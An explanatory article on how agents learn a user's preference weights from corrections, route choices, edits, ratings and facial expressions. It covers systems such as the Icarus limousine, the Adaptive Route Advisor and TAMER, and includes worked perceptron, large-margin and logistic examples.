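# Learning a User's Value Function from Feedback on an Agent's Actions

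## What is a user value function, and how can reactions to an agent reveal it?

A user value function scores an agent's options as a particular user would, so that the agent can choose the highest-scoring one. An agent is any system that acts for someone with some freedom in how it does so, such as a scheduling program, a self-driving car, a household robot, or an assistant built on a language model. Two people may want the same task done quite differently, and the function has to capture that difference. One way to obtain the function is to ask the user in advance, and another is to let the agent act and learn from the user's reactions. The second approach grew out of the adaptive interfaces of the 1990s, which were advisory programs that tailored themselves to individual users.

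*Adaptive Interfaces for Value-Driven Agents* (Shapiro and Gervasio, 2003) gives an early, clear example in which an autonomous limousine drives a passenger along a freeway. Whenever the passenger disagrees with what the car is doing, he calls out an instruction, such as "Slow down!", "Change lanes to the right!" or "Go around that guy!" The car obeys any instruction that is legal. Over time, it should also learn what this passenger likes, so that he needs to correct it less often.

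### Options, features and values

The limousine was to run on Icarus, a framework for building agents. *Evolution of the Icarus Cognitive Architecture* (Choi and Langley, 2018) reviews its three decades of development. An Icarus program is a hierarchy of skills, each a small plan for some kind of situation. The system runs in a sense-think-act loop and works through the hierarchy from the top on every cycle. On the freeway, the program first checks for an impending collision and slams on the brakes if it finds one. Otherwise it checks for a slower car in its own lane. If there is one, the limousine may cruise as it is, slow down, move left or move right, but not speed up. These four choices are its *options*, the actions or sub-plans open to it at that moment.

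Choosing among them takes information about the situation. A *feature* is a measured quantity that may bear on the choice, such as the seconds until impact with the car ahead, the distance to that car, or the gap between present speed and target speed. A *linear value function* multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

value of an option = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

The x's are features, and the w's are preference weights, which set how much each feature counts for this user. Icarus keeps a separate set of weights for each skill. As a made-up example, suppose cruising scores one point for each second until impact and slowing down always scores 5. The car picks the action with the higher score, so it cruises with 6 seconds to impact and slows down with 4. A rule like this, which picks an action in every situation, is a *policy*.

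Icarus originally learned its scores from *reward*, the score given to a single step of behaviour. Reward alone makes for poor driving. Take a passenger who mildly dislikes slowing down (a reward of −1) and hates hard braking (−10), in a car that is closing on a lorry. Cruising costs nothing on this step but forces hard braking on the next. The *action value*, written Q, takes account of what follows. It is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes an action now and then follows a given policy, usually with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ:

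Q(situation, action) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, cruising has an action value of 0 + 0.9 × (−10) = −9. Slowing down has an action value of −1, provided no further penalty follows. An action's *advantage* is how much better it is than what the current policy would achieve on average in the same situation. If the policy cruises here three times out of four and otherwise slows down, its average is 0.75 × (−9) + 0.25 × (−1) = −7.

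| Option | Reward on this step | Action value | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | 0 | −9 | −2 |
| Slow down | −1 | −1 | +6 |

Cruising has a higher reward but a lower action value than slowing down. A passenger who shouts "Slow down!" here is presumably looking more than one step ahead, but he only ranks one option above the other, without giving a number for either.

The limousine needs only a ranking of its options to choose how to drive. If the learner doubled every score, or added ten to each, the limousine would drive exactly as before. So a value function learned from a passenger's reactions need not equal any sum of rewards, as long as it ranks the options as the passenger would in the situations that come up.

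### Legal options and preferences over them

The design rests on what Shapiro and Gervasio call the separation hypothesis, an assumption that Shapiro and Langley had already stated in *Separating Skills from Preference* (2002). It holds that a good way to build an agent is to encode its legal options separately from the preferences over them. Game-playing programs have long done this, with all-or-none rules that determine which moves are legal and a separate numeric function that rates those moves. In the limousine, the skills define the legal options, and the agent uses its values to choose among them.

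The separation makes learning easier because the program already handles the driving, so the passenger only has to shift some weights at the few points where it leaves a choice open. In an earlier Icarus driving experiment, the hand-written program contained 24 pairs of situation and action, while a version that allowed every action everywhere contained more than 20,000. Someone who speaks up a few times an hour could plausibly sort out preferences among 24 alternatives but could not get through 20,000.

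The same separation limits what feedback can change. When a collision is imminent, the program offers only emergency braking, so preference weights have no effect. A passenger who enjoys near misses may train the limousine to follow closely, but not to ram the car in front. This makes the scheme attractive when users may give careless feedback, because the agent can learn only behavior the designer permitted.

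One drawback of this design is that a passenger's complaints cannot add an option the designer left out. If overtaking is not an option, a passenger who would rather pass a slower car than stay behind it will keep complaining indefinitely whenever that choice comes up. Someone also has to decide which driving habits are legal requirements and which are preferences, and for many habits this is not obvious. A two-second gap to the car ahead could be either. Writing most such habits into the skills leaves little to personalise, while leaving most of them to the weights weakens the protection against illegal driving.

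### Reactions, demonstrations and statements

*Action feedback* is any user reaction to something the agent did or proposed. The passenger's shout is a *correction*, which is feedback that names or shows the action the user would have preferred. Edits, ratings, messages and choices among proposals are also action feedback.

In a *demonstration*, however, the user does the task unaided and the agent learns by watching. Shapiro and Gervasio contrast their proposal with behavioural cloning, which turns a record of someone's behaviour directly into a policy. The systems they cite recorded people flying a simulated aircraft, converted the traces into training cases, and derived an automatic pilot from them. This requires a detailed trace of the whole performance. The limousine needs only occasional remarks, some of them quite vague, which it uses to choose among skills it already has. Demonstrations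 also come from the situations that the demonstrator's own driving leads to, whereas a backseat driver reacts to those that the car's driving leads to, which are the ones in which the car needs advice. Feedback and demonstration can overlap, since a passenger who seizes the wheel rejects the car's action and then demonstrates another until he lets go.

With *explicit specification*, the user or designer states the preferences directly, as weights, a reward function, rules or written instructions. This approach has some theoretical support. Shapiro and Schachter (2002), in *User-agent value alignment*, proved that it is always possible to create the necessary conditions for trust between a user and an agent that perceive the world differently. In practice, explicit specification is difficult because the passenger would have to know before the trip how many seconds of delay a lane change is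 worth to him, whereas during the trip he only has to notice that he is annoyed.

An interface is *noninvasive* if it gathers preference data only from what the user does anyway, with no extra questions or ratings. Older papers call this "unobtrusive". Shouting at the limousine qualifies, even though it takes some effort, because the passenger does it to slow the car down now, as he might with a human chauffeur, and the learning is a by-product. A screen that asked him to rate the last lane change from 1 to 5 would not qualify, because the rating does nothing for him when he gives it. Shapiro and Gervasio do not rule out ratings, rankings or general statements of preference, but they prefer to start with what the interaction already supplies because they think personalisation should require little or no extra work from the user.

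*Learning from Shared-Control Overrides* (2026) has since applied the idea to ordinary cars. It treats a driver's pedal presses while adaptive cruise control is running as examples of how that driver wants the car to accelerate. The driver pressed the pedal because the car was too slow, without being asked for feedback. The data came from production vehicles on public roads, but included only one driver and 140 examples.

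### What the car does with a correction

The 2003 proposal for turning a shout into a change of values goes as follows.

  1. The car reaches a point where it has a choice, scores its legal options and begins the best one, say Cruise.
  2. The passenger says "Slow down."
  3. The car checks that slowing down is a legal skill in the present situation. If it is, the car slows down.
  4. The car then alters the weights of both skills, so that in this situation Slow down scores higher than it did and Cruise scores lower.

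(Read literally, the paper's sentence about step 4 gives the higher value to Cruise. That must be a slip, since it would train the car to repeat whatever the passenger had just complained about.)

Step 4 uses a version of the perceptron algorithm, a simple procedure for adjusting weights after a mistake. Shapiro and Gervasio borrow it from INCA, an earlier assistant whose users pick one of several candidate schedules for responding to a hazardous-material incident. INCA had only one function to adjust, but the limousine has one for each skill, so a correction has to change several functions at once.

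In the earlier made-up example, with 6 seconds to impact, Cruise scored 6 and Slow down scored 5, so the car cruised and the passenger objected. Suppose the update lowers the weight on time to impact in Cruise from 1 to 0.9 and raises the constant in Slow down from 5 to 5.5. In the same situation, Cruise now scores 5.4, so the car slows down. The update also changes what the car does in situations the passenger never mentioned. It used to slow down below 5 seconds and now does so below about 6.1. With 20 seconds to impact, it still cruises, because Cruise scores 18 and Slow down scores 5.5. How much one remark changes the car's behaviour in other situations, and in which direction, depends on the features. If the passenger was really objecting to the lorry's badly tied load, and the car has no feature for loads, it will have become more cautious behind every vehicle.

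Some advice is less specific, such as "Go around that guy!", which doesn't specify whether to pass on the left or the right. Because Icarus arranges skills in a hierarchy, the car can accept the instruction at the level of passing and use its existing values to decide the rest. It should not treat the remark as evidence that the user prefers one side.

The car receives no feedback on cycles when the passenger doesn't correct it, so it learns nothing from the long stretches when the passenger sits quietly. This design choice is cautious but possibly wasteful.

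### What Shapiro and Gervasio expected

The researchers planned to test the limousine in a controlled experiment. The agent would start with a fixed set of value functions. The researchers would log each correction and measure disapproval by computing, over a sliding window, the probability of a correction as a function of driving time. They would measure satisfaction separately with a questionnaire, which was sensible since a passenger may also stop making corrections because he has given up.

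They made four predictions:

  - The probability of a correction falls steadily as the car gains experience with the passenger.
  - It levels off at a floor set by the best policy the car can express within its legal skills.
  - The car gets there after an acceptably small number of corrections.
  - Adding parameters to the value functions lowers the floor but slows the approach to it.

The prediction about parameters is the most interesting of these, and it qualifies the one about the floor. Corrections can persist because the skills lack an option the passenger wants, but also because the value functions lack a feature he cares about. If he is nervous only behind lorries, a car that cannot tell lorries from other vehicles will keep annoying him, however many legal options it has. With a feature for lorries, the car can eventually satisfy him, but it has one more weight to learn, and every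 weight requires corrections to learn. The prediction about the number of corrections is the weakest as it stands, because "acceptably small" is not defined by a figure and almost any result could fit it.

They also hoped to compare the limousine with a reinforcement learner, a program that would learn its policy from numeric scores given by the user. They expected the limousine to learn faster and users to find naming an action more natural than giving a score.

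Spoken feedback could speed up learning by making it clearer which action a passenger is reacting to. If the passenger presses a button worth −3, the car has to work out which of its recent actions was at fault and what it should have done instead. Hearing "Slow down!" mostly resolves both questions. But people take a moment to speak, and a car that makes a decision on every cycle may have moved on to another action by then, so it can still be unclear which action the passenger meant.

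Shapiro and Gervasio add that corrections make exploration irrelevant. A reinforcement learner normally explores by trying unfamiliar actions to find out how good they are, but here the user forces the change of policy. Their claim seems too strong, because the passenger speaks up about what bothers him, and the car may still never try a lane change that he would have liked but that neither of them considered.

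The 2003 paper presents the integration as future work, and its results come from the two halves separately. The Icarus agents learned from programmed reward with no passenger aboard, while users of the interfaces picked or adjusted proposals on a screen. The combined experiment seems never to have been published. Another Icarus paper, *A Value-Driven Architecture for Intelligent Behavior*, also covers highway driving, but its abstract describes an agent that calculates its reward internally and mentions no corrections from a user. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest later test, a simulator study with 43 participants. Drivers intervened significantly less often, and were more satisfied, when the car adjusted its speed based on their takeovers.

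## What feedback can an interface collect during ordinary use?

The limousine's passenger could only speak up, but people using software can also pick from a list, ask for a different proposal, overwrite an entry, cut something short, press a rating key or frown. An interface can record all of these reactions, which are listed here roughly from most to least deliberate.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every such signal as a choice. Whatever the user did, he did it instead of other things he could have done, and it was probably one of the better ones from his point of view. To learn from the signal, a designer has to settle two things. One is the *choice set*, which contains everything the user could have done. The other is the *grounding*, which translates each of those possibilities into something the agent might do, because a value function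 scores routes and schedules rather than clicks and frowns. The probability that the user does c is then

P(c) = e^(β × value of c) ÷ the sum of e^(β × value of c′) over every c′ in the choice set

The number β measures how reliably the user picks the better option. At β = 0 he picks at random. At a very high β he always picks the best, so each signal means the chosen option is worth at least as much as every other in the set.

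### Choosing a route

The Adaptive Route Advisor, described in *A Route Advice Agent that Models Driver Preferences* (Rogers, Fiechter and Langley, 1999), gets such choices without asking the user for anything extra. On the opening screen, the driver enters the starting and destination postal addresses and identifies himself so that the program can load his preference weights. The main window then lists two routes, with the total time, distance, number of turns, number of intersections and time on highways for each. The program calculates the highlighted route from the driver's current weights and the other from unfamiliar weights, to explore what else he might like. It shows directions for the highlighted route below the list and draws that route in a map window.

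When the driver clicks "Select" on a route, the program records that he prefers it to every other route on the list. If he clicks "Cancel", the window closes and the program records no preference. He has to choose a route anyway, so giving this feedback takes no extra step. Other route planners of the time presented only one route, so there was nothing to compare it with.

When a user chooses one of N routes, the choice yields N − 1 comparisons, because the user prefers the chosen route to each of the others. It does not show how the user would rank the remaining routes. A choice among four routes therefore gives three comparisons. A full ranking would give six, but few people would rank four routes for an ordinary trip.

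The highlighting is a weak point because a driver in a hurry can click "Select" without looking at the other route, and the program will count the click as support for the weights it already has.

### Asking for something different

A driver who likes neither route can open the "Modify" menu and ask for a route that is faster or shorter than the highlighted one, or that has fewer turns, fewer intersections or less highway time. The program raises the weight on that attribute and lowers the others until it finds a significantly different route, which it adds to the list. If he dislikes all the listed routes, he can use the "Route" menu to ask for one as different from them as possible. The program finds it by penalizing every stretch of road that a listed route uses.

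Suppose, with made-up figures, that a driver sees routes A and B, asks for something shorter, gets C and selects it.

| Route | Minutes | Miles | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 22 | 9.0 | 12 |
| B | 25 | 8.5 | 5 |
| C | 27 | 7.5 | 9 |

Compared with B, route C saves a mile but takes 2 more minutes and 4 more turns. If each weight w says how much the driver dislikes one more unit of something, his choice implies that

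w(mile) > 2 × w(minute) + 4 × w(turn)

Compared with A, route C saves 1.5 miles and 3 turns but takes 5 more minutes, so

1.5 × w(mile) + 3 × w(turn) > 5 × w(minute)

Had he simply accepted A, the program would have got one comparison instead of two.

The request itself is also evidence of what the driver values. A driver who picks "Shorter" from the five-item menu has chosen it over "Faster". Jeon and colleagues interpret spoken instructions in the same way. A robot could obey "Do not go into the water" by standing still, but a person who wanted that would have said so. The Route Advisor, however, uses the request only to guide its search and trains on the driver's final selection.

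Rogers and colleagues also planned to use satellite positioning to observe which route the driver actually took. If he left the recommended route, he presumably preferred his own. They expected this data to be noisier, since he might just be lost, but thought the noise would cancel out over enough trips. Mistakes cancel out only if they have no pattern, however, and a driver who misses the same badly signed exit every week will appear to prefer the detour.

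### Building a schedule with INCA

INCA, the crisis scheduler whose learning method Shapiro and Gervasio borrowed for the limousine, makes such choices part of a longer task. *Evaluating Computational Assistance for Crisis Response* (Iba, Gervasio and colleagues, 1998) describes an early version. The user plans the response to a simulated chemical spill or fire, choosing from 49 possible actions and 25 types of resource, such as crew members and fire engines. An emergency guidebook determines which actions are legal. For example, the user may use a dry chemical extinguisher, but not water, on a fire involving a flammable, toxic solid.

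This version first finds a similar incident in its library, adapts the old schedule and displays it. The user can add or delete a job, change its start time or duration, or switch it to another resource. Menus present each repair one decision at a time. To move a job, for example, the user chooses earlier or later, and then by how much. INCA may suggest a default value, which the user can accept or ignore. The user can put the schedule into effect at any time, then request an update on the spill and continue revising.

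The 1999 version learns from choices between whole schedules. In each round, it displays a set of candidates and the user picks one to develop further, until he has an acceptable schedule. Each pick counts as a preference for that schedule over the others displayed. Five rounds with four candidates each would give 15 comparisons from a single incident. These choices are a little harder to interpret than a choice of route, because the user may pick a schedule that looks easy to fix rather than one he would want to carry out as it stands.

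The user can also direct the search in as much detail as he likes. The request "Improve schedule" lets INCA look for any improvement, but he can also name a particular hazard and specify the actions, start times, durations and resources for dealing with it. Shapiro and Gervasio point out that a request to improve one aspect of the schedule also indicates that this aspect matters to him.

Gervasio, Iba and Langley (1999), in *Learning User Evaluation Functions for Adaptive Scheduling Assistance*, tested INCA with four types of simulated user, which differed in their value functions and in the level of advice they gave. More detailed guidance led to faster learning. Langley, in *Adaptive User Interfaces for Personalized Services*, adds that linear value functions gave useful predictions "even when false", presumably meaning when the user's real function was not linear.

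Detailed guidance probably helps because a vague request lets INCA change many things at once, and any of them could explain the user's choice. But the experiments used synthetic users, which never get tired. Real users must decide how many resources to use, which ones, when to start and for how long for every action they schedule in full, possibly while a toxic leak is spreading. The experiments are good evidence that detailed guidance is worth more per interaction, but they don't show whether people in a crisis would give it.

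### Overwriting and interrupting

Sometimes the user edits the program's suggestion instead of choosing from a list. In 1994 Hermens and Schlimmer built an adaptive form filler that predicts entries from earlier forms and lets the user overwrite them. The program can record both its own entry and the user's. The user clearly prefers his entry to the suggested one, but it is less clear that he prefers it to everything else he could have typed. In a field with 50 possible values, his correction gives 49 comparisons if we assume he prefers his entry to every other value, and only one if we don't.

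Roboticists have tried both interpretations, as Jeon and colleagues explain. When a person pushes a robot arm aside, one method compares only the improved path with the original. Another treats the push as a choice among all the pushes the person could have made. This needs a grounding, because the push moves the arm at one moment while the value function scores whole paths. The method looks for the path closest to the original that passes through the new position. Leaving aside a correction that keeps the two ends in place, this is

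new path = original path + A⁻¹Δq

where Δq is the push and the matrix A⁻¹ spreads it smoothly over the rest of the path. The robot then assumes that the person preferred this bent path to all the other bent paths he could have produced. It learns more from each push than the cautious method does, but it may credit him with comparisons he never made.

An interruption is less informative because the user offers no replacement. News Dude, a talking news agent that Billsus and Pazzani described in 1999, lets the listener cut off a story. Doing so shows that he would rather stop than hear the rest, but not what he would like instead.

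The same reasoning applies to a robot's off switch. At any moment the person can press it or do nothing. Doing nothing stands for the whole path the robot was going to follow, and pressing the switch at time t stands for the path up to t followed by staying put. Pressing it therefore implies that

value of (path up to t, then staying put) ≥ value of (whole planned path)

If the value of a path is the sum of the values of its steps, the steps before t cancel out, so the feedback counts against what the robot was about to do. If a person reacts late to something the robot has already done, the robot will attribute the feedback to the wrong action.

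### Ratings, and how the screen affects them

In Knox and Stone's TAMER framework, a person watches an agent and rates its actions by pressing one key for good and another for bad. The interface records each rating as +1 or −1, along with what the agent was doing at about that moment. The agent learns to choose the action it predicts will get the best rating.

It is hard to tell what a user is comparing an action with when they rate it, because the interface may never observe the behaviour they expected. Jeon and colleagues cite studies showing that people reward and punish an agent according to how well it does relative to their expectations. They therefore treat a reward as a preference for what the agent did over what the person expected, and a punishment as the reverse.

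Ratings intrude on ordinary use, and in several TAMER studies people gave many early on and very few later. In *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*, Li, Hung and colleagues (2013) tested whether changing what the screen showed would keep people giving ratings. They recruited 70 people to train an agent to play Tetris in a web browser, as often as they liked over seven days. They excluded 19 who never started or who logged in with the wrong ID, which left 51.

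The 16 people in the control group saw only the game. Another 16 also saw a bar chart of the number of lines the agent had cleared in each game. The other 19 saw a bar chart of the agent's uncertainty about its moves, measured roughly by how much the current board differed from the three most similar boards that had already received feedback. The learning algorithm was the same for everyone and used neither chart, so the charts could affect the agents only by changing how people trained them.

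| Screen | Feedback, compared with control | Training time, compared with control | Lines cleared per game after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game only | – | – | 926.5 |
| Game and performance chart | 165% more | 220% more | 1,241.8 |
| Game and uncertainty chart | 390% more | 128% more | 645.1 |

The performance and uncertainty charts both significantly increased the amount of feedback (p = 0.034 and 0.016, respectively), but the differences in final scores were not significant (p = 0.267 and 0.24). The study is therefore good evidence that the screen affects how much feedback people give, but only weak evidence that it affects its quality.

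Still, Li and colleagues have a plausible explanation for the scores. People with the uncertainty chart rated a much wider range of boards, including ones with a tall pile in the middle, where feedback probably did little good. The more selective people in that group trained better agents. The uncertainty bar shrinks after any rating of a similar board, sensible or not, so people may have been giving feedback to shrink it. In an earlier TAMER experiment, agents designed to make poor moves whenever feedback became sparse also got more feedback and performed worse.

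### Reading faces

In *Face valuing* (2016), Veeriah, Pilarski and Sutton tried to replace most button presses with facial expressions. In their simulated task, inspired by prosthetic arms, an agent chooses a grip for an object and then moves forward to grasp it. The user has his own view of which grip is right. He can press a single button, which gives the agent a reward of −5 and sends it back to the start. Software also tracks 23 points on his eyebrows and mouth through a webcam, and the agent uses their positions to predict future reward ten times a second.

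The agent starts with no knowledge of what the expressions mean. It learns from the button presses which expressions go with penalties, and then starts to change grip without waiting for the button. In the hardest test, where every object was new, the user pressed the button an average of 137.4 times over 15 objects with the face-reading agent, compared with 623.6 times with an agent that received only the object's identity and the current grip.

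That is 78% fewer presses, but the comparison overstates the camera's benefit. The other agent could not apply what it learned about one object to the next, so it was bound to do badly when no object was repeated. When there were only two grips to choose from, the other agent did better than the face-reading agent. All the data came from one well-trained user, who did not know which agent he was training but had been told to be as expressive as possible.

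A more basic limitation is that the agent's value function scores the user's facial expression rather than the grip. The agent learned to keep switching grips until the user looked pleased, but it did not learn which grip he prefers for each object. He presses the button less often but still has to watch every grasp.

Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, filmed 561 visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam as they spent up to 15 minutes training an agent to play a Super Mario game. The agent learned only from keypresses, but the researchers told some visitors that their expressions would count too. Some also saw a leaderboard that ranked their agent against those of the family or friends training alongside them. After excluding 63 people, the researchers trained a neural network to predict whether each keypress was positive or negative from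 the two seconds of video around it.

The network was right 66% of the time for visitors in neither condition, 70% for those who thought their expressions counted, 73% for those with a leaderboard and 78% for those with both. Random guessing gets about 50%. Agents retrained on the predicted ratings did only a little better than agents retrained on random ratings, except in the group with both conditions. The leaderboard also significantly improved the agents that visitors trained with keypresses, which fits the Tetris result for the performance chart.

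So faces were easiest to read when people were partly acting. The network's task was also easier than a real interface's would be, because it only classified faces at moments when a visitor had pressed a key. Without key presses, the software would have to detect when a person was reacting to the agent and ignore unrelated expressions, such as a smile at a sister's joke.

A robot can even learn from what people did before it arrived. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a robot that could reach its destination by crossing a spotless carpet. People must have avoided walking on the carpet, so the robot should avoid it too.

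### Getting the alternatives wrong

An interface often has to guess the choice set, meaning the options the user was choosing between. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys a packet of peanuts with flashy packaging because he didn't notice the other packet, which costs less and contains more peanuts. A robot that assumes he considered both will conclude that he likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

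Made-up numbers show how the error arises. Let β = 1, and suppose the robot gives equal probability to two hypotheses, that the shopper values the flashy packet at 2 and the plain one at 1, or the reverse. If he considered both packets, he would buy the flashy one with probability e² ÷ (e² + e¹) = 0.73 under the first hypothesis and 0.27 under the second. After he buys the flashy packet once, the robot assigns 73% probability to the first hypothesis, and after five such purchases it assigns more than 99%. But if he noticed only the flashy one each time, the formula gives his choice a probability of 1 under either hypothesis, so the robot should have stayed at 50% however many purchases it observed.

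The interfaces above can make similar mistakes:

| What the user does | What the interface takes the alternative to be | What may really have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Selects a route | Any other route on the list | He read only the highlighted one |
| Overwrites an entry | Any other value the field accepts | He typed the first value that would do |
| Interrupts a story | Hearing it to the end | His phone rang |
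| Presses the key for "bad" | The behaviour he expected | He expected something the agent cannot do |

Freedman and colleagues measured how much worse a robot performs when it is wrong about which options a person chose from. They used small simulated worlds where the robot has to reach a goal and may have to cross lava. A simulated person demonstrated the best path from one set, and the robot interpreted it as a choice from another set. The researchers then compared the robot's performance with how it would have done had it known the right set. The median loss was zero for every type of error, so a wrong set often did no harm.

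Losses were large, averaging 2.06 and reaching 24.7, when the two sets only partly overlapped and the best path was in the robot's set but not the person's. When the robot's set contained all of the person's options plus extra ones that included the best path, losses averaged 0.23 and reached at most 1.6. Very large losses occur when the person's choice is the worst path in the robot's set. In one example, the person chose the better of two poor paths, and the robot inferred that he preferred long paths that crossed as much lava as possible.

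Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers err on the side of assuming a large set of options. If the set includes everything the person could really have chosen, his choice will at least look better than the options he turned down. This does not help with the peanuts, where assuming a larger set was the mistake, because the shopper noticed only one packet and turned nothing down.

Giving users more ways to react enlarges the choice set. If a robot accepts pushes, spoken instructions and an off switch, someone who presses the switch has also chosen not to push or speak. Jeon and colleagues call this choice between types of feedback a *meta-choice* and suggest that robots learn from it as well. But this works only when the user knows about the other options, so it would not work for a driver who has never found the "Modify" menu.

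## How are preference weights computed from choices and corrections?

The learner receives choices and corrections as comparisons, each with a chosen option and a rejected one. It looks for preference weights that score the chosen option higher than the rejected one in as many comparisons as possible. Suppose a driver sees these two made-up routes and selects B.

| Route | Minutes | Turns |
|---|---|---|
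| A | 20 | 4 |
| B | 23 | 2 |

Route planners work with costs, so the best route is the one with the lowest total. Let w(minute) and w(turn) be what one more minute and one more turn cost this driver. His choice implies that

3 × w(minute) < 2 × w(turn)

so a turn bothers him more than an extra minute and a half of driving. Infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy this, and different methods pick different ones.

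### The differential perceptron

The Adaptive Route Advisor learns with a rule that Rogers and colleagues call the differential perceptron. If the chosen route already has the lower cost under the current weights, the program leaves them alone. Otherwise it applies

new weights = old weights + η × (features of rejected route − features of chosen route)

where η is a small step size. This lowers the weight on whatever the chosen route has more of and raises the weight on whatever it has less of.

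In this example, a route's score is the weighted sum of its minutes and turns, and lower is better. Both weights start at 1. Route A takes 20 minutes and has 4 turns, so it scores 24. Route B takes 23 minutes and has 2 turns, so it scores 25. The program predicts that the driver will take A, but the driver takes B. Subtracting the chosen route's values from the rejected route's gives (−3, 2). The program multiplies this difference by η = 0.1 and adds the result to the weights, which become (0.7, 1.2). Route B now scores 18.5 and route A scores 18.8, so the program ranks B first, as the driver did.

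A step always moves the gap between the two costs in the right direction, by η times the squared length of the feature difference. Here the change is 0.1 × (9 + 4) = 1.3, so B's cost goes from 1 above the other option's to 0.3 below it. With η = 0.01, it would take eight steps to make B's cost the lower one.

When there are many comparisons, the program goes through them repeatedly until the weights stop changing or it reaches a limit. If some set of weights fits every comparison, the perceptron will eventually find one. Otherwise, the weights keep changing, and their final values depend partly on which comparisons came last.

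The rule is also sensitive to units. If the map stores time in seconds, the equivalent starting weights are 1/60 and 1, and the feature difference is (−180, 2). The same step of 0.1 gives weights of about −18 and 1.2. The program correctly ranks B above A, but it now treats every extra second as a benefit. A designer can avoid this by rescaling the features so they vary by similar amounts, or by taking smaller steps.

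### Large margins

The perceptron stops as soon as the chosen route is ahead, however narrowly. Fiechter and Rogers (2000), in *Learning Subjective Functions with Large Margins*, instead look for weights that put it ahead by a clear gap. Their method is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves exactly:

  - Minimise the sum of the weights plus C × (the sum of the slacks).
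  - For every comparison, require: cost of rejected route − cost of chosen route ≥ 1 − slack.
  - Require every weight and every slack to be zero or more.

The required gap of 1 is arbitrary, since doubling all the weights would double every gap. Only the size of the gap relative to the weights matters, so the program keeps the weights small. A *slack* measures how far a comparison falls short of the required gap, and C sets how heavily the program penalizes that shortfall. Without slacks, a single contradictory choice would leave the program with no solution.

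For the choice of B over A, the gap is 2 × w(turn) − 3 × w(minute). Any weight on minutes makes it smaller, so if C is above 0.5, the solution that minimizes the objective puts a weight of 0.5 on turns and none on time. A planner with these weights would drive the man around for an hour to avoid one turn. If C is below 0.5, the best solution sets both weights to zero and accepts the slack.

Fiechter and Rogers prevent this by requiring time and distance to carry at least 10% of the total weight. This means w(minute) must be at least one ninth of w(turn). The solution becomes about 0.067 for minutes and 0.6 for turns, so one turn is now worth 9 minutes. That still seems like a lot, but the planner will not choose a long detour.

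The ban on negative weights is just as important. A standard support vector machine, the best-known large-margin method, minimises the sum of the squared weights and permits negative ones. From this one choice it would learn −0.23 for minutes and 0.15 for turns, so it too would treat delay as a benefit. *Calendar Assistants That Learn Preferences* (Oh and Smith, 2005) describes PLIANT, a calendar assistant that suggests candidate schedules and adds constraints to a support vector machine's optimisation problem each time the user selects one.

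### Allowing for noise

People do not always choose the same way twice. The choice formula from Jeon and colleagues handles this by giving every option some probability. With only two options, it becomes the logistic or *Bradley-Terry* model:

P(driver picks B over A) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (cost of A − cost of B)))

When the costs are equal, the probability is one half. As B gets cheaper, it approaches 1 without reaching it. The learner looks for the weights that make the driver's actual choices most probable taken together. It can do so in small steps, which with β = 1 are

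new weights = old weights + η × (1 − P(chosen)) × (features of rejected route − features of chosen route)

This is the perceptron rule with an extra factor for how surprising the choice was, equal to one minus the probability the model gave it. At weights (1, 1), the model gives B a probability of 0.27, so the factor is 0.73 and the weights move to about (0.78, 1.15). B still rates slightly worse, with a probability of 0.49. A second update moves the weights to (0.63, 1.25) and raises the probability to 0.65. Updates continue even after the model predicts the choice correctly, but they get smaller.

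With only this choice in the data, the weights would grow forever, because larger weights always make the choice more probable. Designers usually prevent this by adding a penalty for large weights. Contradictory choices also stop the growth. If the driver faces routes A and B four times and picks B three times, the best fit gives B a probability of 0.75, which means a cost gap of about 1.1 (the natural logarithm of 3). With C = 2, the linear program instead sets the gap to 1 in favor of B, the majority choice, and it would do the same if he had picked B 99 times out of 100. The perceptron's weights would keep changing.

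Other noise models are possible. Sebag, Akrour and Schoenauer (2015), in *Learning with the human in the loop*, describe one in which a person faced with two equally good options errs half the time. The probability of error falls in a straight line as the difference in value grows, and reaches zero at some threshold. The learner does not know the threshold, so it averages over thresholds from 0 to M, where M is its estimate of how inconsistent the person is. If the person prefers the better option by a margin z smaller than M, the model gives that choice a probability of

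1/2 + (z ÷ 2M) × (1 + ln(M ÷ z))

The model allows no errors beyond M, so one accidental wrong choice in an easy comparison would permanently rule out the person's true weights. Under the logistic model, the same mistake would only make them less likely.

In simulations on a small grid world, Sebag and colleagues found that the learner's estimate of the person's inconsistency affected how many errors the simulated person made. A learner that assumed few errors from a mildly unreliable person did better in the short run than one that assumed many errors from a more reliable person. Assuming many errors made the learner's estimates vaguer, so it kept presenting pairs of nearly equal value, and those were the pairs people got wrong. The simulations leave out any annoyance real people might feel at being shown such similar options.

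### The route-ranking study

Rogers and colleagues tested the differential perceptron on 24 people. Each person received 20 trips between intersections in the Palo Alto area, printed on paper maps. Each trip came with four routes. The planner had optimised one for time, one for distance, one for number of intersections and one for number of turns. The person ranked the four from best to worst, which gave six comparisons per trip and 120 per person. The researchers then ran the perceptron through each person's comparisons up to 100,000 times with a step size of 0.001.

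The weights were checked by ten-fold cross-validation, which fits them on nine tenths of the comparisons and predicts the remaining tenth, repeating this until every tenth has been predicted. Each person's own model predicted their choices better than chance, though far from perfectly. A single model trained on all 2,880 comparisons was right only about half the time, no better than chance.

This is good evidence that drivers differ, and it favours learning separate weights for each driver. The comparison may slightly understate how well a shared model can do, though. Pooling 24 people's rankings produces many contradictions, which the perceptron handles worst. A logistic fit to the same data might have picked up any preferences the drivers shared. The personal scores could also be slightly too high. Someone who ranks A above B and B above C must rank A above C, so if the researchers split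 comparisons from the same trip between the training and test sets, some of the test answers followed from the training data.

Rogers and colleagues compared people by their *exchange rates*, which are ratios between two weights. An exchange rate of 30 between time and turns means the driver will accept up to 30 more seconds of driving to save one turn. The rates varied greatly. Two of the 24 drivers would apparently accept a much longer route to improve it in some other way, while two others would sacrifice almost anything for a shorter one.

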